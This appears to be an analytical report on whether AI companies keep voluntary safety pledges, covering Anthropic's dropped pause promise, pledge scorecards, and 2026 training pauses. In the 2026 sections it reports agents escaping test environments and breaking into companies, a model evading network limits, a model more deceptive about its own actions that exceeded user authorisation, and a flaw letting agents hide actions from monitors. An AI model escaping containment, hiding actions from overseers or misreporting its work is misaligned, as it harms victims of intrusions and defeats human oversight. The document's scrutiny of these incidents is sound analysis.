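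External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic then receives a nearly complete copy and publishes an assessment. The reviewer may criticise the company but has no power to stop it. Anthropic says that it wants outside review of other reports too, but that no established organisations yet do this work.

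The rule for changing the policy stayed almost the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust.

### The company's reasons

In version 3.0, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so the world might not be safer if only one paused. If others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

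This argument works only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its own models add to it. In Gan's model, one company's restraint still lowers the risk, which counts against the argument. But the companies in his model are all equally careful, while Anthropic worries that less careful developers would take its place.

Jared Kaplan made the same case to TIME, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models (quoted in Futurism). He also denied that the change was a U-turn and said that a company that stopped would probably lose its relevance while others went ahead (quoted by Mowshowitz).

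Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, and he says its main purpose was to correct design flaws. He says neither a new danger nor a recent disappointment with governments prompted it. The worst flaw concerned the levels above ASL-3, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. RAND had written that its highest security level was not currently possible.

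Karnofsky also doubts that anyone can write a good rule for pausing years in advance. He had once imagined that models would cross a recognisable line into danger, early enough for a warning to be useful and clearly enough for governments to act on it. The long uncertainty over ASL-3 persuaded him otherwise. If Anthropic paused alone while the danger was that unclear, he expects it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but does not think he can describe them precisely enough to commit to one.

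### The people who relied on it

Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise simply because it had made it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the argument took place, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with abandoning it. But he and Mowshowitz object that Anthropic benefited for years from a promise it was not going to keep.

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He also points to an old exchange in which a sceptic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the sceptic could not have read it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, thinks the promise let Anthropic dismiss its critics,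 recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He suspects that it also helped to attract investors, but says he cannot confirm this.

Anthropic's employees have given different answers. Hubinger maintains that he was explaining where the company's lines were and never claimed that it could not move them. Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important decisions as a result. He also says he always described such policies as a route to regulation, with escape clauses for companies whose rivals did not follow.

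Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes much more. He writes that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 suggested a far more "ironclad" commitment than the one in version 3.0. He thinks this was poor judgment, including on his part. He agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment but rejects the charge about regulation, saying the company had hoped to show that such commitments worked so that governments would write them into law.

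Thomas has no obvious reason to invent a failing of his own, so his admission is good evidence that outsiders had grounds to rely on the promise. The admission doesn't show how many of them relied on it, or how many would have chosen a different job or supported different laws.

He also mentions that a wide group of staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, both of which still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. So for about a year, outsiders still read the old promise while staff discussed its replacement. A company can hardly announce every draft, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the final changes only very recently. But someone deciding in mid-2025 whether to work for Anthropic would have wanted to know that the company was discussing a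 replacement.

Some critics believed Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier assurance. Ruben Bloom recalls that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, employees pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason not to worry. Habryka acknowledges that the evidence for the earlier assurance is mostly private conversation. Anthropic put the promise to pause, however, in bold type.

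### Dropping a promise before it came due

Anthropic could have kept the promise until it had to choose between pausing and going ahead. Williams and Freund write that pausing at that point would have made it fall behind, while invoking its exception for rivals would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer Anthropic's actual course of dropping the promise, explaining why and adding other measures. Karnofsky adds that waiting had a downside, because staff were setting priorities and assessing risks under rules that he considered harmful.

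Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early showed more integrity than quietly breaking the promise later. But he argues that a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still face consequences. Public anger was the only thing that enforced the old policy. When Karnofsky treats the anger as one more reason to avoid hard commitments, Mowshowitz replies that it was the enforcement working as intended. He now wants Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" and say it is "intending" to do things.

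The early withdrawal also meant that no one would find out whether the prospect of public anger could hold Anthropic back if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by the spring of 2026 the odds had fallen to about zero.

Critics also feared the effect on other companies. Williams and Freund note that many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that some will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in exchange. Mowshowitz expects other developers to be less willing to make sacrifices for safety now that Anthropic has endorsed the logic of racing. Chris Painter of METR was concerned about Anthropic's own policy, telling TIME that without fixed thresholds, risk could build up gradually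 with no single moment that raises alarm.

Karnofsky replies that companies were not going to pause on their own anyway, and that regulators are better off knowing this. This fairly answers the complaint that the change sent governments the wrong message, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about other developers. A company that would never have paused might still have spent money on safeguards to avoid admitting that it wouldn't, and Karnofsky himself says the old policy worked this way.

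### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic moved slightly back toward its earlier promise on 2 April, when it issued version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In it, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of its commitments requires a pause. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification. The new sentence allows for a pause but sets no condition that would require one.

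More versions followed, including version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes since the previous report. They concern the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, the dates that reports cover, what the company may redact, and how it reviews the reports. The list does not include restoring the promise to pause. That autumn, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, was still citing the promise's removal in a public exchange with Amodei.

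In November, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. This is weak evidence, and it leaves unclear what the activation required Anthropic to do.

On 30 November Anthropic announced the delay in training its next model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before starting, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The 2023 policy would have required a similar delay if the company's safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic was now free to choose both the standard and the length of the delay. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period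 in a way that significantly hurt its own interests.

### Why the promise did not last

Anthropic officially attributes the promise's removal to pressure from rivals, while Karnofsky attributes it mainly to the rule being unworkable. The two causes reinforced each other. The rule was unworkable because it might have required a pause of several years, and a pause that long would do far less harm to a company with no competitors.

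Competition does not fully explain the removal, though. Anthropic also faced rivals in May 2025, when it put the ASL-3 protections in place after narrowing the security standard. Nine months later, it abandoned requirements that it did not know how to meet in time. This suggests that companies are more likely to keep a promise if they can do so without pausing development. But the ASL-3 protections also cost far less than a pause of several years would have, so the comparison does not show whether feasibility or cost made the difference.

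Anthropic's power to amend the policy was another, separate cause. It let the company drop the promise without breaking the policy or publicly invoking the exception for rivals, though it gave the company no reason to drop it. Karnofsky objects that the rewrite took a year of laborious work, so the company could hardly change its commitments at will. But all of that difficulty came from within Anthropic and its governing bodies, and nobody who had relied on the promise could refuse the change.

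The evidence may never show which of the three causes mattered most, because all three were present throughout and the main witnesses either made the decision or work for the company that made it. A developer that faced the same competition under a rule it could not rewrite would be a more informative case.

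## Which other safety pledges were kept and which lapsed

Anthropic's promise to pause was unusually demanding, so it may be a poor guide to how AI companies treat their promises in general. In 2023 and 2024, groups of companies made the same safety promises at the same time, and researchers have since counted how many kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous flaws, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no process for checking compliance.

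Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

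Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI led with 83%, ahead of Anthropic on 80% and Google on 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
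| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The watermarking figure is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other half still averaged 84%. For model weights, Wang and colleagues give 17% elsewhere in the paper. The two figures differ because they score Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another.

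Companies did best at keeping promises that also helped sell their products. All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitment.

A company could score low without breaking a promise. The companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and a detailed account of how they guard their weights could help a thief. High scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

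The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, provides some newer evidence on information sharing. It describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which members or what they had shared. OpenAI told the institute that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Yet the earlier study had given OpenAI full marks for information sharing, partly because the company had agreed to give a US government institute access to its models.

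### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise in May 2024 when they signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Anyone could therefore check whether a company had published its framework on time.

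By December 2025, twelve of the twenty developers had published a safety framework. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues say in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that the other eight failed to honour their commitment. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

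The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline. Its index does not cover the other six companies.

In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and announced that most of the original sixteen signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI, both of which later counted among the twelve. NVIDIA, which joined after the first sixteen, was still missing from METR's list in March 2025 but had published a framework by December. The UK government added the later signatories to its page only on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit.

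Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made a separate pledge in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. But the signatories had promised to run tests, which they could do without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results.

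### How much the frameworks promise

A count like METR's would include any company that published a framework, even if the framework committed it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the text of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible.

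The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the combined best practices reached 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing.

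The wording is so loose that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitment. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. They acknowledge that their benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their scores measure how much companies have promised, so a company that promised little could score low without having broken any commitment.

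In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked its own reviewers to grade the frameworks, using evidence organised around similar criteria. They gave Anthropic a B-minus, OpenAI a C-plus, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-minus and xAI a D. We cannot tell from letter grades whether the frameworks improved on their earlier percentage scores, but the reviewers still found that companies rarely gave numerical thresholds.

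They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for instance, now lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. Over the same period, Google DeepMind added sections to its framework on manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta described in more detail how its models might cause harm.

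This is some of the best evidence that companies are more likely to keep commitments that are less burdensome, because the same companies, facing the same rivals, extended the less burdensome parts of their frameworks while weakening the most burdensome one. But the law may explain part of the difference. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so they can no longer abandon it as freely as they can rewrite a promise to pause.

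### Individual promises

OpenAI made one of the few safety promises with a number in it. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI much smarter than people under human control, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

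The promise was less precise than it looked because OpenAI had not said how much computing power it would provide each year. After ten months, it could have argued that most of it was still to come. OpenAI also said that other teams would continue the work, and outsiders could not add up how much computing power those teams used. The superalignment team competed for chips with the rest of OpenAI. Pressure from other developers may have made OpenAI's products seem more urgent, but Fortune's account does not establish that.

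Google's promise on weapons lasted much longer. In 2018 the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, referred to a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

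Google therefore cited competition as part of the context for the change, though it described a contest between countries as well as companies. Military contracts would also have been attractive without any rival. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reversed their earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Each reversal may have made the remaining bans more expensive, because a company that kept its ban would leave that business to more competitors.

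Google was also late with a safety document. Under the White House commitments, it had agreed to publish a report for each significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. A model card summarizes a model's capabilities and safety tests. Writing one costs a large company very little, but keeping the promise can cost far more if it means holding back a finished model until the document is ready.

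Other promises lapse even though they take almost no effort to keep. In 2025, after someone made unauthorised changes to the instructions that guide xAI's chatbot, the company published the instructions and promised to update them regularly. When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026, the latest update was from December 2025. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2024 and was still publishing the instructions for its new models.

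Anthropic kept a more expensive promise in early 2026. It had ruled out the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it lost a Pentagon contract after refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use. The promise may have bound the company, though its leaders might have refused even if they had never announced any limits.

The limits were also narrow. Journalists asked Amodei about the model's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic had already given up a broader ban on military work, so although it made some sacrifices to keep its remaining promise, that promise was smaller than the original.

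### Whether costly and precise promises fail more often

The table sorts these promises by how much they cost to keep, how clearly the companies worded them, and whether they had a deadline.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe models' capabilities (White House) | Very low | Fairly clear | None | All 16 companies did |
| Update published chatbot instructions (xAI) | Very low | Vague | None | No update for about six months |
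| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Low | Clear | February 2025 | 12 of 20 had by December 2025, some late |
| Report on a new model (Google) | Low unless it delays a launch | Fairly clear | Around release | About three weeks late |
| Give 20% of compute to superalignment (OpenAI) | High | Clear amount, unclear schedule | Four years | Reportedly not delivered |
| Avoid weapons and some surveillance (Google) | High | Fairly clear | None | Withdrawn after more than six years |
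| Pause if safeguards fall short (four developers) | Very high | Mostly vague | None | Weakened or voided |
| Refuse two military uses (Anthropic) | High | Clear but narrow | None | Kept, at the cost of a contract |

Three of the four costly promises lapsed. That fits the view that companies give up promises when they become expensive, but four cases are too few to establish it. If every costly promise had an even chance of surviving, at least three out of four would lapse 31% of the time. The four are also not a random sample, because people write about promises that have caused a dispute. Including the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic put in place in 2025 would change the count to three lapses out of five. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) likewise says that a comparison of six ways of governing AI can suggest patterns but cannot show causes.

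Companies kept the easier promises more often, but not always. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories did not produce a document that their competitors had written.

The table doesn't show that precise promises fail more often than vague ones. The pledges to pause, which were mostly vague, lapsed, while Anthropic's clear limits on military use survived. Precision also makes a failure easier to notice. If OpenAI had promised its superalignment team "substantial" computing power, nobody could have shown that it fell short.

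Vague promises can even count as kept by default. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation. The commitment did not define success, so they gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that lapses are easier to notice than kept promises, which rarely make the news. DeepSeek's unpublished tests show how good conduct can go unrecorded. But broken promises can go unnoticed too. The shortfall in OpenAI's computing power became public only because people who knew about it spoke to a reporter. The White House and Seoul counts are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers started with a full list of signatories rather than with reported lapses.

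Even a clear lapse does not prove that competition caused it. In both counts, the companies competing most intensely did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74% on the White House commitments, against 41% for the other ten signatories. All six published the framework they had promised at Seoul, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories.

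If competition were the main reason companies neglect their promises, the opposite result would be more likely. The leading companies may have complied because they attract more attention, which makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered and more damaging. Some of the others may have seen little point in writing a plan for dangers that their models did not yet pose. However, these counts mostly cover promises that are easy to keep, and too few companies have made harder ones to allow the same comparison.

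## Companies that slowed down in 2026, and why

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next one. Both companies also held back finished models while rivals kept releasing theirs. These cases are the best evidence that a company will sometimes slow down while its competitors advance. They are weaker evidence that a company's own commitments can bind it, because only one of the slowdowns was clearly required by an earlier promise.

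### OpenAI's summer pauses

The first pauses came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of these agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, when they escaped the test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found its training may have encouraged this. In one training run, agents had learned to probe their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and some earned rewards for results they got that way. OpenAI therefore had reason to distrust its training as well as its security.

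OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. This pause lasted two weeks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

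OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

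Of the 2026 slowdowns, this one comes closest to showing that a framework can bind a company. OpenAI applied the stricter rules on suspicion alone, even though it had an incentive to deny the danger. *Path to Astra* does not cite the framework's exception for competitors' conduct. But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and it was rewriting the framework at the time.

The slowdown was expensive for OpenAI, which says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring, which continues after the pause, uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

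Much of the research continued, however. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The average leaves out anyone who ran no experiments, so the total number of experiments may still have fallen. OpenAI linked the increase to wider use of its coding agent and more available computing power. Holding back a large run could have freed chips for smaller experiments, though OpenAI has not said that it did.

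### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to work offline got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, OpenAI did not meet that standard.

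OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (the use of its models inside the company), according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This suggests that customers kept their access throughout. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

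During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, so some of the work behind the release was preserved. The decision may also have made commercial sense, because few businesses would want an assistant that misreports what it has done.

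### Anthropic's withheld models and delayed training

Anthropic's longest delay was with Mythos, which it announced in April but considered too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued to restrict the model's successors, reserving Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations in September.

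In June, the US government forced Anthropic to keep another model, Claude Fable, offline for at least a week. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix a jailbreak first, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, considered this impossible without removing much of the model's ability to write code. The episode shows that a government can stop a release, but it is not evidence of whether a company will keep its own commitments.

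Anthropic also paused some training over the summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during earlier tests.

The November measures went further. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, postponed full internal use of a frontier model, and paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Tech Trenches says the pause covers some newer models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei says the training delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. He will extend the delay if he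 is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for research on safety, security and alignment. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

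The rule causes little delay while each new model is only a slightly better research assistant than the last. If a new model made research 20% faster, the work researchers do in 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they would lose about 2.3 days. If the new model made research ten times faster, they would lose 12.6 days. The delay is therefore longest when models are rapidly speeding up their own development, which is the situation Amodei wants to control.

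### What caused each slowdown

| Slowdown | Length | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | February to June | Its own judgment of the danger |
| US government keeps Claude Fable offline | At least a week in June | Government demand |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI holds back its largest run | Until 28 August | Break-in, and signs of danger in new models |
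| OpenAI slows Astra's development | About four weeks | Rule in its safety framework |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | Probably its own models' break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 11 days | Model's escape to the internet |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | No October release | Failed internal tests |
| Anthropic delays its next model's training | At least six weeks | Its own decision to raise its standards |

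Incidents explain more of these slowdowns than written rules do. A company that has just lost control of its agents has good reason to stop them even if it never promised to, because another break-in could harm the company as well as its victims. OpenAI also said it needed an approach beyond its existing framework, so the framework alone can't account for everything it paused.

Companies do not always respond to incidents publicly and promptly, though. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

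Legal pressure may have contributed. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI was scheduled for that week. In August, members of Congress were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. A company might stop voluntarily to try to avoid stricter orders. But the timing alone doesn't show that legal pressure changed either company's decisions.

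Commercial reasons are also hard to rule out. Anthropic's delay gave it time to protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios he believed more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). If he is right, the pause was partly a way for OpenAI to keep its staff. A company can have both commercial and safety reasons for a decision, but the commercial reasons make it harder to attribute the decision to a promise.

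The November delay is the hardest of these slowdowns to explain by outside pressure. If Amodei is right that no incident prompted it, Anthropic's leaders had some freedom to slow down despite competition and were willing to use it. The delay doesn't show that a commitment forced them to, because Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause.

### What rivals did in the meantime

A few days before OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios described the two companies as publicly diverging. But given what Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, it had probably already paused some of its training when it made that statement. A company deciding whether to slow down can therefore be wrong about what its rivals are doing, even if it reads all their announcements.

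OpenAI's September pause is a clearer example of a company stopping while others advanced. During the 11-day pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. These launches are not evidence that a rival gained ground because OpenAI had paused, since the companies would have done most of the training before the pause.

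OpenAI did not visibly fall behind after its summer pause. It released Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman was promoting his own product, but the release at least shows that OpenAI could still launch a major model within weeks of pausing. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra put OpenAI at a more obvious disadvantage, because it had no such model to sell in October while Anthropic was selling Sonnet 5.5.

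The best evidence that Anthropic lost ground is Amodei's own estimate of how far the Mythos delay set the company back. He may have had reasons to exaggerate, and nobody can observe how far ahead the company would have been if it had released Mythos in February. The effects of the November delay would not appear until 2027, when the next model is ready.

These results fit Gan's model, in which a short delay does a racing company little harm but a deep slowdown does a lot. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, counting two weeks as exactly 14 days. They show that a company can stop for a few weeks without dropping out of the race, but not what it would do if it needed to stop for a year.

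### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Outsiders know about most of these pauses only because the companies announced them. OpenAI has said how long its summer pause lasted but not when it began or ended. In August the company described its largest run as planned, and in September it said it had "restarted" the run, so it isn't clear whether it interrupted training or delayed the start.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed the incident behind its September pause in training. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, someone relying on the company's announcements would have thought that training was still paused. A rival might have relaxed in response, or pressed ahead to take advantage.

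Independent experts have had only a partial view. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found during an earlier trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

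Anthropic's delay raises similar problems. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so its staff might have seen the original training plan, but their review ended before training was due to start. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The newsletter mainly objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume.

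Tech Trenches also complains that the products earning money that quarter arrived on schedule. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But outsiders never saw a schedule for those products either, so the claim that they were on time can't be verified. The release dates do show that Anthropic could release new products while delaying the start of its next training run.

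The 14-day rule may be even harder to check. Anthropic would have to record which research used the new model and decide whether each project was mainly about safety or capabilities. Many projects could be both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and more useful. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge where to draw the line between the two, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check compliance or publish a record. In his analysis of the essay, Mowshowitz writes that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

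Critics had already raised broader doubts in the summer. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' changes of pace a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify. He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. OpenAI's September incident supports his concern, because a model reached the internet 23 days after the company restarted its largest run under new security requirements.

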